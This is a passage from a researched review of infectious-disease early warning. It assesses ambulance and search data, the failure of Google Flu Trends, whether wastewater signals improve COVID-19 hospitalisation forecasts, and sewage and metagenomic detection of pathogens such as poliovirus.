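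Ambulance and emergency-call data appear to give longer leads, but the evidence is thin. Duijster, Doreleijers and colleagues (2019), in *Utility of emergency call centre, dispatch and ambulance data for syndromic surveillance*, reviewed 44 studies and systems. Of the 24 described in peer-reviewed papers, only six had their lead measured against other data, all for respiratory illness. Most leads were one to three weeks. In New York City, emergency calls rose two to three weeks before laboratory reports. In Belgium, ambulance data showed an unusual rise two days late. A Melbourne study reported a lead of about two months, which Duijster and colleagues doubt because calls peaked outside the influenza season.

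In two of the studies, ambulance-call surveillance missed several known outbreaks, mainly of gastrointestinal illness. Few people call an ambulance for vomiting, so a small outbreak may add only a handful of calls. Even for influenza, the call types chosen in New York covered 58% of patients with influenza-like illness, and only 22% of calls of those types were for such patients. None of the reviewed studies confirmed that the pathogen in the comparison data had caused the extra calls.

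Getsova and Rangelova averaged published results from several types of data. Overall, sensitivity was 53% and specificity 88%, compared with 47% and 92% for emergency department data. They describe emergency department data as the most sensitive, but its sensitivity was below their overall average. The average lead was 5.75 days, and they give a general range of 2 to 14 days before laboratory confirmation.

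These averages give large and small studies equal weight, and they combine sensitivity to individual cases with sensitivity to epidemics. One study found that complaint codes identified 44% of individual patients with acute respiratory illness. In another, a system detected every seasonal influenza epidemic it was tested on but no seasonal rise in adenovirus, which causes colds and stomach upsets. A system that always misses about half the patients can still detect an epidemic, so an average sensitivity of 47% doesn't mean that emergency data miss half of all outbreaks.

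### The rise and failure of Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was the best-known attempt to track an illness from web searches. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They began with weekly counts of the 50 million most common American searches between 2003 and 2007. For each search, they fitted a simple regression to the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, as reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They then combined the 45 best-matching searches into a single index.

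Google Flu Trends published its estimates about a day after each week ended, while CDC figures took one to two weeks. The estimates were also accurate at first. Olson, Konty and colleagues (*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, 2013) calculated that the model explained 91% of the variation in national CDC figures during the years used to build it. In live use, it kept matching national and regional figures well until March 2009.

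Flu Trends almost completely missed the first wave of a new H1N1 influenza virus that began to spread in the spring of 2009. Olson and colleagues found that its estimates captured only 3% of the total illness above the normal seasonal level nationwide. In New York City, influenza-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency visits, while the Flu Trends estimate for New York peaked at 1.4%.

Google Flu Trends was fitted to winter epidemics, but the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic came in spring. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) argues that the original model partly detected winter rather than influenza. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so many terms would fit by coincidence. They removed some of these by hand, including terms about high-school basketball, but the remaining terms could still include others that rose every winter for reasons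 unrelated to influenza.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes a new Flu Trends model that Google introduced in September 2009, built with data from the start of the pandemic. When applied to the spring wave in hindsight, the model captured 94% of the excess illness. But in the winter of 2012/13, it put the national peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with the CDC's 6.1%, and placed it three weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

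Correlation ignores scale, so it would not have revealed the problem. Flu Trends still explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in national figures in 2012/13, even though its total for excess illness was 2.7 times too high. In spring 2009, the original model had explained 91% while missing nearly all the excess illness.

Many people blamed Google Flu Trends' high estimates on alarming news coverage, which may have led healthy people to search for influenza. That could explain part of one winter's error but not two years of high estimates. *The Parable of Google Flu* puts more weight on changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have increased influenza searches without any increase in illness. The evidence is circumstantial because Google never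 published the 45 original search terms, but searches about treating influenza and distinguishing it from a cold were correlated with the model's errors.

Google could have corrected much of the error as it appeared. By Google's own account, it retrained the model only once a year and didn't use CDC data during the season. *The Parable of Google Flu* reported an average error of 0.49 percentage points for Flu Trends and 0.31 for a projection from older CDC figures. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches were useful when combined with official data. For the 2014/15 season, Google introduced a model that used CDC data continuously. Less than a year later, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that the company would stop running its public site and offer the data to research institutions instead.

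### Different illnesses, same symptoms

A rise in coughing can come from influenza, COVID-19, whooping cough or several other infections. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* (Meckawy, Stuckler and colleagues, 2022) cites an Australian study on detecting whooping cough from children's emergency visits. Monitoring these visits gave no earlier warning than ordinary reporting because respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of cough in young children, caused much of the rise and fall in visits.

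Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell which disease caused the symptoms. Another study in the same review used American emergency data to suggest that COVID-19 symptoms had begun in October 2019. Doctors in Wuhan didn't report the first cluster of unexplained pneumonia until more than two months later, so another respiratory virus is a much more likely explanation.

Diseases with more distinctive symptoms should be easier to tell apart. An Italian system that tracked measles-like illness crossed its alert threshold twice, 54 and 11 days before the first official measles report. The 11-day lead is plausible for a disease that doctors may be slow to recognise. The 54-day lead is harder to believe, since measles would have had time to pass through several rounds of infection before the first official report. A different illness with a rash could have caused that alert.

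Results for gastrointestinal illness are mixed. Adedire, Love and colleagues (2024) reviewed 29 studies in *Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance*. Sixteen suggested that symptom-based surveillance could detect infections earlier than traditional surveillance, and four more suggested this with reservations. Seven were unclear, and two found no early detection. The successes mostly involved widespread seasonal illness. Swedish web searches rose two to three weeks before laboratory reports of norovirus, and an English helpline gave up to four weeks' notice of the norovirus season when vomiting made up at least 4% of calls for two weeks in a row.

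Small local outbreaks are much harder to detect. Meckawy and colleagues cite an analysis of a past outbreak of cryptosporidium, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. The analysis found that if nine in ten patients had rung the national helpline, their calls would still have had only an even chance of triggering an alert before officials learned of the outbreak by other means. Adedire and colleagues excluded outbreaks from contaminated food and water, so their more favourable results don't apply to this kind of outbreak.

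People's behaviour can also change without any change in infection. Two American experts told Duijster and colleagues that fear of Ebola, together with caution among ambulance services, had inflated the number of suspected cases. When surgeries close for a holiday, some patients go to emergency departments instead, while others wait until the surgeries reopen. A baseline can allow for Christmas because its date is known, but it can't allow for future news coverage. Sewage data avoid this problem because news coverage doesn't affect how much virus people shed.

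### Working alongside laboratories

Baum and colleagues argue, as do Adedire and colleagues, that symptom data should complement laboratory reports. Symptom data can show quickly that more people are ill, and tests can then identify the cause. If family doctors report more diarrhoea, for example, laboratory results can show whether rotavirus or norovirus is responsible. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an alert should prompt doctors to test more patients and for more pathogens. A false alarm then takes up some staff time and produces a batch of negative tests, which is much less disruptive than closing schools by mistake.

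Laboratory confirmation is a good way to avoid confusing one pathogen with another, but waiting for it uses up some of the warning. A three-day lead is worth little if officials wait four days for results before they act. The alert still saves time if it leads to tests that doctors would otherwise have ordered later or not at all. That is most likely outside the usual season, when few doctors suspect influenza. Symptom data can also reveal a widespread illness for which no test exists yet, although they can't identify it.

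## Whether early signals improve forecasts and decisions

A signal can rise days before case counts do and still not improve a forecast, because the case counts may already show where the epidemic is heading. A stricter test is whether adding the signal makes forecasts more accurate than those based only on past cases or hospital admissions. For the test to be fair, each forecast can use only the figures available on the day it is made.

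In a hypothetical city, weekly reported cases rise from 100 to 200 to 400. The viral load in sewage runs a week ahead of them, so today's load points to 800 cases next week, but extending the case curve also gives 800. Months of data like this would show a one-week lead and a nearly perfect correlation, but the sewage data wouldn't improve any forecast. They can help only when growth changes. If infections have just peaked, the case curve still points to 800, while the sewage data might point to 500. Such weeks are rare, and with as much noise as in the Dutch data, one low reading could easily be chance.

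Economists call this a Granger causality test, after the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the second series beyond what that series' own past allows. The first series doesn't have to cause the second. Infections affect both sewage and hospital admissions, so sewage data could help predict admissions without causing them.

### The forecast to beat and how to score it

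The usual baseline is an autoregressive forecast, which predicts a series from its own recent values. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, used a simple one for American case rates:

cases(t + a) = c + b0 × cases(t) + b1 × cases(t − 7) + b2 × cases(t − 14)

The model forecasts *a* days ahead, using a constant *c* and weights *b0*, *b1* and *b2* learned from recent data. To test an indicator, the researchers added its current value and its values from 7 and 14 days earlier, each with its own weight. Even without an indicator, the model was competitive with many of the best models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the source of the CDC's official forecasts.

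Forecasters usually give a range as well as a single number. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the range, so 95% intervals should have a coverage of about 95%. Very wide intervals would achieve this easily but tell officials little. The interval score therefore penalises both width and misses:

score = (u − l) + (2/q) × miss

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits, q is the share of outcomes that should fall outside them, and the miss is how far outside them the outcome fell. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, q is 0.05 and 2/q is 40. Suppose a hospital's 95% interval for admissions is 80 to 120. If it gets 110 admissions, the score is 40, the width of the interval. If it gets 125, the score is 40 + 40 × 5 = 240. An interval from 60 to 140 would score 80 in both cases. The weighted interval score combines the scores of several intervals of different widths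 with the error of the median forecast.

### Five indicators and American case counts

McDonald and colleagues tested five indicators. Three came from medical insurance claims, two measuring visits for COVID-like symptoms and one measuring visits with confirmed COVID-19. The fourth was the share of Facebook survey respondents who knew someone ill nearby, and the fifth was Google searches about losing smell or taste. Every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, they forecast case rates 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 hospital regions. They retrained the model for each forecast on the latest 21 days of data, generally using the version available at the time.

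Most of the indicators made the forecasts modestly more accurate, though one of the two symptom measures barely helped. UBC's *Your Google symptom searches could improve COVID modelling* (2022), a press release from McDonald's university, reports a gain of about two to four days of lead time. This presumably means that forecasts with an indicator could look two to four days further ahead with the same accuracy. When the researchers replaced the indicators with random noise, the gain essentially disappeared, so the indicators contained real information.

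But most of the gain came when cases were flat or falling. During upswings, which McDonald and colleagues defined as a rise of at least 25% in a week, some of the insurance indicators made forecasts worse. The indicators also tended to lead cases by less during upswings, when an early-warning system would need them to lead by more.

Google searches were the only indicator that improved forecasts on average during upswings. However, Google published these data at least a week late throughout 2020, and the researchers used them as if there had been no delay, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The researchers reasonably argued that Google could avoid the delay. Search data were also missing for about two-thirds of the regions on average, and the researchers filled the gaps with zeros.

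Visits with confirmed COVID-19, one of the two indicators with the largest overall gains, are close to being a second case count. They may have helped mainly by averaging out errors in the first one. McDonald and colleagues similarly suggest that the benefits were less clear in forecasts for whole states because case counts are less noisy at that level. This fits Olesen and colleagues' suspicion that a second measurement of current conditions can matter more than a few days' notice.

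### Sewage and hospital admissions

In Germany, changes in the viral load in sewage preceded changes in COVID-19 hospital admissions, but sewage data didn't improve the best forecast. Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, found that viral load correlated best with admissions 8 days later, at 0.86, compared with 0.81 for same-day admissions. They then forecast admissions a week at a time for 68 weeks between 2022 and the end of 2023. Their best model was ARIMA, a standard method that predicts from past values and its own recent forecast errors. Its average error was 4.8% without sewage data and 5.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

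Adding sewage data also raised the interval score, adjusted for the number of admissions, from 39 to 47. Radermacher and colleagues call this difference significant, although the two confidence intervals overlap. When they compare average errors, they treat overlapping intervals as inconclusive.

The forecasts were for a seven-day average of admissions, which was easy to predict from its own past. On the first day of each forecast, six of the seven days in the average had already happened. Across the whole forecast week, the mean was three of seven. Wastewater data therefore had little room to improve the forecasts.

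Sewage data did seem to help weaker models. With it, the average error of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, fell from 8.5% to 6.6%, although this drop was also within the margin of uncertainty. That error was still higher than ARIMA's average error without sewage data.

A short calculation shows why the baseline matters so much. If two forecasts have independent errors with standard deviations a and b, the best weighted average of them has an error of

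ab / √(a² + b²)

Suppose a sewage-based forecast has an error of 30%. Combining it with a case-based forecast that also has an error of 30% reduces the error to 21%. If the case-based forecast has an error of only 10%, combining the two reduces that error only slightly, to 9.5%. A real model also has to estimate how much weight to give each forecast from limited data, which can turn such a small gain into a loss.

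The baseline in New York State was easier to beat. Hill, Alazawi and colleagues (2023), in *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations*, used data from 109 treatment plants serving 13.8 million people between April 2020 and June 2022. Adding sewage data reduced the forecast error by 5% for single catchments, 11% for counties and for the state as a whole, and 15% for regions. The comparison model used admissions on the day of the sample, the share of positive tests, vaccination rates, and local health and population data. Admissions on a single day don't show whether admissions are rising. An autoregressive model would include that trend, so some of the gain might disappear against one.

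*EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gain. The study forecast weekly admissions in Virginia up to four weeks ahead, using data from October 2021 to December 2023. Its model predicts admissions and viral load together from recent values of both. During surges, the model's 95% intervals for admissions four weeks ahead contained the actual number 65.9% of the time, compared with 43.1% for ARIMA.

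That gain of about 23 percentage points may come more from the new model than from the sewage data. When Adiga and colleagues gave ARIMA the same data, its coverage during surges rose only to 43.7%. The new model also beat ARIMA on the weighted interval score when the new model's sewage data were two weeks old, a delay that would erase a lead of one to two weeks. Running the new model without sewage data would show how much the model and the data each contributed.

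Adiga and colleagues also ran Granger tests on short stretches of the data. During surges, viral load mostly led admissions by one to two weeks. At other times the relationship weakened or reversed, so that past admissions helped predict viral load. A reversal is plausible after a peak, since people keep shedding the virus for weeks. But the researchers identified surges from the admissions curve, and an official at the start of a rise can't yet be sure that it is a surge.

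*Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a cleaner comparison by Johnson and colleagues, who forecast hospital admissions in American states with and without wastewater data. Adding the wastewater data barely changed overall accuracy, but it made forecasts much better for some places and dates and much worse for others.

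| Study | Forecast | Baseline | Result with the signal | Publication delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and colleagues | Cases, 7–21 days ahead | Autoregressive | Modest gain, mostly outside upswings | Included, except for Google searches |
| Radermacher and colleagues | Admissions, next 7 days | ARIMA | No clear change | Ignored |
| Adiga and colleagues | Admissions, 4 weeks ahead | ARIMA | Coverage in surges of 66% instead of 43% | Simulated at one and two weeks |
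| Hill and colleagues | Admissions, 10 days ahead | Same-day admissions, test positivity and local data | Error 5–15% lower | Ignored |

### Hindsight and changing conditions

Testing forecasts on data that were corrected later can make them look better by as much as the gains in the table. When McDonald and colleagues repeated their tests with the final data, the forecasts looked up to 10% better. The ranking of the indicators also changed. The two symptom measures from insurance claims performed about equally well on the final data, but the one with smaller revisions was clearly better on the data available at the time.

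New York's results probably benefit from hindsight in another way. Most sites took one sample a week, and Hill and colleagues estimated the days in between by drawing a straight line from each sample to the next. The same practice accounted for most of the apparent lead in Bengaluru. When they tested their first New York model on randomly chosen records from the period it was trained on, its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with actual admissions. For the following months, the correlation was only 0.33.

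The second drop also reflects real changes in the epidemic. The first model's training data ran from April 2020 to March 2022, mostly before Omicron, so the relationship it had fitted between sewage and admissions was probably out of date. Hill and colleagues got better results by retraining on data from March 2022 onwards, although sewage data then reduced the error by only 7%. In Germany, admissions peaked in the autumn of 2022 but viral load peaked in December 2023, so the same load did not correspond to the same number of admissions. Frequent retraining helps with this drift, but it leaves the model with less data on how sewage changes before a surge.

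Smoothing can make a signal more or less useful. Adiga and colleagues got better forecasts after filtering noise out of the sewage data. Radermacher and colleagues smoothed theirs using only past data, from the previous four weeks, as a live system would have to. This probably delayed the signal and shortened its lead time.

Forecast length explains the disagreement less well. In Virginia, sewage data seemed to help more at longer range, as one might expect, since extending the admissions curve works badly there. But in McDonald and colleagues' tests, the gains generally shrank as the forecast range increased.

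Published results may also be too favourable. Song and colleagues warn that studies in which the signal failed are probably under-represented. The evidence supports modest gains in some places and periods, with the largest where good clinical data are missing. In Germany, a random forest that used only sewage data had an error of 6.7%, about the same as one that used both sewage and admissions data. A health authority with late or incomplete hospital data could therefore get a useful forecast from sewage alone.

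### What officials can do with a few days

Hill and colleagues estimate that wastewater's ten-day lead over hospital admissions in New York shrinks to seven or eight days in practice, since laboratories report 80% of samples within two days and 90% within three. Weekly sampling adds an average delay of 3.5 days. If results take two days and officials take another two to agree on a response, they have 10 − 2 − 3.5 − 2 = 2.5 days left. This assumes that they trust the first high reading, and filtering out noise could easily take longer than the 2.5 days they have.

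Two or three days' warning can be enough for a hospital to call in staff, move supplies or postpone planned operations. New restrictions work too slowly to prevent the admissions that sewage data predict, because many of those patients are already infected and shedding the virus. Restrictions can only reduce later admissions. If infections double every 7 days, acting 2.5 days sooner means acting when infections are about 22% lower, and acting 8 days sooner means acting when they are less than half as high.

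Whether to act also depends on how often the warning is right. Hill and colleagues compared two-week trends in pathogen levels in sewage with trends in admissions ten days later. Pathogen levels rose before 56% of the rises in admissions. When they counted only changes of more than 10%, 58% of the rises in sewage levels were followed by a rise in admissions. At that rate, a response is worthwhile on average only if the harm it prevents when the warning is right is worth more than 1/0.58, or about 1.7, times its cost. Putting extra nurses on call may well meet that threshold, but closing schools because of one rising trend would be much harder to justify.

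Forecast ranges need similar caution. During surges in Virginia, even the best model's 95% intervals missed the outcome in a third of four-week forecasts, when they should have missed only one in twenty. A hospital that used the upper limit to decide how many beds to keep free could have run short of beds.

Officials often need only a category, not an exact number. *A multi-city COVID-19 categorical forecasting model utilizing wastewater-based epidemiology* describes a model that predicts categories such as how close a city's hospitals are to running out of beds. It forecasts up to three weeks ahead for six American cities, and including wastewater data improved its performance. Song and colleagues cite a Mexican study in which a model classified weeks as surge or non-surge with about 80% accuracy one and two weeks ahead, while a regression on the same data predicted case numbers poorly.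 But accuracy alone can make a warning system look more useful than it is. If only one week in five is a surge week, a system that never warns is also right 80% of the time.

A health agency can use both sewage and clinical data. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains how the Forecast Hub combines forecasts of hospital admissions from teams across the United States, usually for the next one to four weeks. One of these forecasts can come from a sewage-based model, and combining it with the others limits the error when the sewage signal is misleading.

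These studies score forecasts but don't test whether the forecasts improved anyone's decisions. Researchers could test this by asking officials to write down their plans before seeing the sewage data, then recording whether they change those plans and what happens next. The benefit might be easiest to measure in a single building, where staff can respond within hours. Song and colleagues cite 28 months of monitoring at 12 long-term care facilities, where the sewage signal came before 32 of 53 confirmed outbreaks and after 12 of them. A care home can test its residents the same day, so even one day's warning could be useful. As with polio, finding the virus may be reason enough to act.

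## Finding a pathogen before anyone is diagnosed

Sewage testing can also detect a pathogen that is normally absent. Random noise matters less here, because a genuine positive is important even if the measured concentration is five times too high. Prolonged shedding also causes fewer problems, because there are no older infections. But the test has to detect the pathogen when very few people are infected, and it must almost never give a positive result when nobody is. A programme that tests 1,000 samples a week with a specificity of 99.9% still gets about one false alarm a week.

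### How detection thresholds set the lead

Suppose sewage testing detects an outbreak once N1 people have caught the pathogen, and doctors make the first diagnosis once N2 people have. If infections grow exponentially at rate r, the lead is

lead = ln(N2 / N1) / r

If sewage testing detects an outbreak at 100 infections and doctors detect it at 400, infections double twice between the two detections. That takes 6 days if infections double every 3 days and 28 days if they double every 14 days. Faster growth shortens the lead time, but in both outbreaks officials could act at 100 infections instead of 400.

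Laboratory delays remove that equality. If sewage results take 5 days longer than a diagnosis, the lead falls to 1 day in the fast outbreak and 23 days in the slow one. By the time the sewage result arrives, about 320 people have caught the pathogen in the fast outbreak and about 130 in the slow one.

N1 depends heavily on how much virus the infected people shed. Shah, Gwee and colleagues (2021), in *Wastewater surveillance to infer COVID-19 transmission*, cite a calculation that one infected person in 100,000 is enough for detection if that person sheds a billion copies per gram of faeces and the test can detect 2 copies per millilitre. In the invented town of 100,000 used earlier, the test would need 40 billion copies a day in the wastewater. The person in that calculation would release 200 billion, but someone shedding 4.8 million copies per dry gram would release only about 140 million,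 so it would take nearly 290 such people to reach the limit.

N2 depends on how many infections lead to a diagnosis. It can be in the hundreds for poliovirus, which paralyses fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infects. Almost everyone without immunity who catches measles gets a rash, so sewage testing has much less chance of detecting it before a diagnosis unless families avoid doctors.

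### Positive samples from before the first COVID-19 cases

Shah and colleagues reviewed 92 studies and found 13 in which sewage contained the COVID-19 virus before the first reported case in the community. The leads ranged from 2 to 63 days. Some are easy to believe, such as the six-day lead in Amersfoort. Dutch researchers found the virus in the town's sewage in early March 2020, when the epidemic had already reached other parts of the country. They had found none in samples taken three weeks before the first Dutch case.

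The longest lead comes from northern Italy, where wastewater samples taken in Milan and Turin on 18 December 2019 tested positive for SARS-CoV-2. Italy reported its first locally acquired case on 21 February 2020. The review describes a Brazilian study that found the virus in sewage from November 2019, more than 90 days before Brazil's first case, although this falls outside the review's range.

Nobody could have issued a warning from these samples at the time, because PCR needs a known genetic sequence and scientists did not publish the new virus's sequence until January 2020. Clinical tests also took time to develop and distribute, so a long lead over the first reported case partly reflects how late doctors began testing.

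The threshold formula offers a rough check on such claims. If infections in Italy had doubled every 3 days, as they did in much of Europe in March 2020, they would have doubled 21 times in the 63 days before the first reported case. A single infection in December would have grown to about two million, which clearly didn't happen. With a doubling time of 7 days, one infection would have grown to only 512. The earliest infections may also have died out before later ones took hold, or some of the positives may be false.

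The most surprising claim came in June 2020, when the University of Barcelona's *SARS-CoV-2 detected in waste waters in Barcelona on March 12, 2019* (2020) announced a positive sample from 350 days before the city's first case. The virus could not plausibly have spread steadily from then on. Even if infections had doubled only once a week, a single infection would have grown to more than the world's population in less than eight months. A few infections could have died out unnoticed, but the laboratory evidence was also weak.

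Science Integrity Digest's *SARS-CoV-2 in Barcelona sewers* (2020) points out that the finding rested on one sample, which the researchers apparently never retested. Only two of five PCR tests were positive, and the test that should have confirmed them was negative. The researchers did not sequence the virus or report negative controls, which are virus-free samples that reveal contamination. Outside experts told Zimmer and Minder (2020) of *The New York Times* that contamination or poor storage could have caused the result. The same team's findings from early 2020, including a positive 41 days before the first case, are more credible because many samples were positive and most tests agreed.

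Shah and colleagues also suspect publication bias, so the 13 early detections are weak evidence of how often sewage testing finds a virus before anyone is diagnosed. The studies did not share a definition of a positive sample, and a team that counts one faint reaction will find a virus sooner than a team that requires several.

### Warnings in schools and nursing homes

*Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* (Kappus-Kron, Chatila and colleagues, 2024) compared weekly sewage tests from a campus of 600 students and 115 staff in upstate New York with the COVID-19 cases reported there during the 2021/22 school year. Sensitivity was 82 to 100% and positive predictive value was 59 to 78%, depending on how much virus counted as a positive and which period was checked for cases.

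The high sensitivity is less impressive than it looks because 27 of the 28 samples contained at least a trace of the virus. The table gives the counts that the published percentages imply for cases within seven days of a sample.

| Sewage result | Case reported | No case reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable amount | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Trace only | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Nothing detected | 0 | 1 | 1 |
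| Total | 16 | 12 | 28 |

If any trace counts as a warning, sensitivity is 100%, but it would also be 100% if every sample counted as one. Specificity is only 8%, which the study's abstract leaves out of its reported range of 67 to 78%. A case followed 59% of the warnings, barely more than the 57% of all samples that a case followed. Counting only measurable amounts works better, catching 14 of the 16 periods with cases, and 14 of its 18 warnings are correct. Some of the other four may also have been correct, since the school had no routine testing programme and could have missed infections.

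The amount of virus in the wastewater best matched the number of cases one day later. Samples travelled to the laboratory overnight, so even same-day analysis would have left no advance warning. Kappus-Kron and colleagues conclude that the virus could be spreading in the school before a warning arrived.

In nursing homes, sewage testing missed many more infections. Keck, Adatorwovor and colleagues (2024), in *Wastewater Surveillance for Identifying SARS-CoV-2 Infections in Long-Term Care Facilities, Kentucky, USA*, analysed 780 samples from six homes, taken two to four times a week. For residents' infections, sensitivity was 48% and specificity 80%. When they included staff, sensitivity fell to 31%, perhaps because staff may not use the toilet at work and had to stay at home after testing positive. Some residents wore incontinence briefs, so their faeces never entered the sewer. At one home,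 the sampling point also received sewage from a neighbouring apartment complex, which probably explains high readings in a month without known cases.

Raising the threshold for a positive result to 30 copies of the virus per millilitre increased specificity to 92% but cut sensitivity to 40%. Waiting for a second positive sample can also reduce false alarms. *Detecting and supporting COVID-19 outbreak response in a small-scale nursing home* reports positive sewage samples in weeks 1, 6, 19, 36 and 37 of monitoring, with no reported cases in any of those weeks. Requiring two positive weeks in a row would have prevented the first three alarms, but it would delay detection of a real outbreak by a week.

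A positive sample can also come from someone who has recovered. Shah and colleagues describe a residential building where a patient returned from a healthcare facility on 8 July 2020 and the sewage tested positive the next day. Another resident turned out to be infected, but the virus in the sewage could have come from either person.

### Polio in Israel and New York

Israel's 2013 outbreak is a much clearer success. Yaari, Kaliner and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling the spread of polio in an IPV-vaccinated population*, trace its detection to a routine sewage sample taken on 9 April in Rahat, a Bedouin town in the south. On 28 May, the result showed wild poliovirus, which had not circulated in Israel since 1988. Older samples then showed that it had been in Rahat's sewage since at least 6 February.

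Since 2005, Israel had vaccinated children only with inactivated polio vaccine, which prevents paralysis but does less to stop the virus from multiplying in the gut and spreading. In July, almost 6% of stool samples from the Bedouin population (51 of 895) contained the virus. Nobody was paralysed during the outbreak, so there was no first case to show how much earlier sewage testing had found the virus. Without that testing, doctors might not have noticed the virus until it reached someone without protection.

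The health ministry immediately offered inactivated vaccine to people who had missed doses. On 5 August it began giving oral vaccine, which produces stronger immunity in the gut, to children under 10 in the south, and two weeks later it extended the campaign nationwide. *Vaccination uptake and income inequalities within a mass vaccination campaign* reports that the ministry also expanded sewage sampling, from monthly to weekly, at sites serving as much as 80% of the population. The last positive sewage sample came in April 2014.

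Yaari and colleagues estimate that 42% of Bedouin children under 10 had caught the virus by the end of 2014, compared with 57% if there had been no oral vaccine campaign. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 22 to 65% and 35 to 74%. In their model, an earlier start would have prevented more infections, even with fewer children vaccinated, though the outbreak may have lasted longer. The first oral doses came 118 days after the Rahat sample. The laboratory result took 49 of those days, and the decision and preparations took the other 69.

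The first warning of polio in New York in 2022 came in July, when doctors confirmed that an unvaccinated adult in Rockland County had paralytic polio. The virus descended from the weakened live virus in oral vaccine, which can occasionally regain its ability to cause paralysis as it spreads. *Wastewater Testing and Detection of Poliovirus Type 2 Genetically Linked to Virus* (Ryerson, Lang and colleagues, 2022) describes how health agencies then tested sewage from across the area, including samples originally collected for COVID-19 surveillance. A Rockland sample from 23 May contained virus linked to the patient's, but nobody had tested it for polio before the diagnosis. An earlier test could have given officials several weeks' notice.

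Sewage testing was more useful for showing where the virus had spread. Between March and October, 89 of 1,076 samples tested positive, and these came from 10 of 48 sites. Three counties had repeated positive samples linked to the patient. Officials ran vaccination clinics and information campaigns in places with low coverage, and on 9 September the state declared an emergency so that pharmacists, midwives and some ambulance staff could give the vaccine.

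Large catchments made the New York City results harder to interpret. World Health Organization guidelines recommend sampling sites that serve no more than 300,000 people, but some American plants serve over five times as many. The only one of the city's samples clearly linked to the patient was an extra-large sample from a smaller area upstream.

Finding poliovirus in sewage doesn't always mean that an outbreak has begun. People who recently received the oral vaccine abroad can shed the vaccine virus for weeks, so laboratories have to sequence a positive sample to tell whether the strain is dangerous. *Wastewater Surveillance for Poliovirus in Selected Jurisdictions, United States, 2022–2023* found two separate introductions into New York but no poliovirus in the other five states and cities that took part, and calls the value of routine testing outside an outbreak unclear. That judgment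 is reasonable for most American cities, but it seems too cautious for places with low vaccination coverage, given what routine testing found in Israel.

### Sequencing everything in the sample

PCR finds only the pathogens that a laboratory has chosen to look for. Untargeted sequencing, also called metagenomic sequencing, reads genetic fragments from everything in the sample, and software compares them with known genomes. It could in principle detect a virus that nobody has seen before. Most fragments in sewage come from harmless organisms, however, so a laboratory has to read an enormous number to find a few from a rare pathogen. If it reads n fragments, then

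expected pathogen reads = n × pathogen's share of the genetic material

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an early-warning research project now called SecureBio Detection, has tried to measure that share. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many people had each of 11 viruses. If 1% of the population catches the COVID-19 virus in a week, its predicted share of the reads is between 0.38 and 240 per billion, depending on the study. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments should therefore expect 240 from the virus at the upper figure, but has only about a one in three chance of finding any at the lower one.

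Differences in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of this range, which greatly affects cost. Grimm and colleagues estimated the annual cost of weekly sequencing at one site, assuming that detection requires 100 reads in total. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest cost across the studies.

| Type of virus and method | Detection by the time 1% have been infected | Detection by the time 0.01% have been infected |
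|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, enriched | $69,100–$101,000 | $69,100–$287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to detect because it spreads through faeces and is much more abundant in sewage. Enrichment uses molecular probes to pick out genetic material from a chosen list of viruses before sequencing. It increased the COVID-19 virus's predicted share 65-fold in one study and 750,000-fold in another, and Grimm and colleagues could not explain the difference. But a truly new virus wouldn't be on the list, and enrichment could make it harder to find.

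The cheaper target, detecting a pathogen once 1% of people have been infected, may be too late. In a city of a million people, that means 10,000 infections. If doctors would recognise the new disease after 1,000 infections and infections double every 7 days, sewage monitoring would detect it 23 days after doctors did. Monitoring that could detect it at 0.01%, or 100 infections, would do so 23 days before doctors. These figures leave out the time needed for sequencing and analysis.

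Rice (2024), in *NAO Cost Estimate*, shows how such delays raise the cost. In a simplified form of his model, the number of reads needed per day is

reads per day = (r + β) × K / (b × c) × e^(r × delay)

Here β is the rate at which infected people recover, K is the number of pathogen reads required for detection, and c is the share of the population infected by the time of detection. The factor b converts the share of people currently infected into the pathogen's share of the reads. If infections double every 7 days, a one-week delay between taking a sample and finishing its analysis doubles the sequencing needed, and a two-week delay quadruples it.

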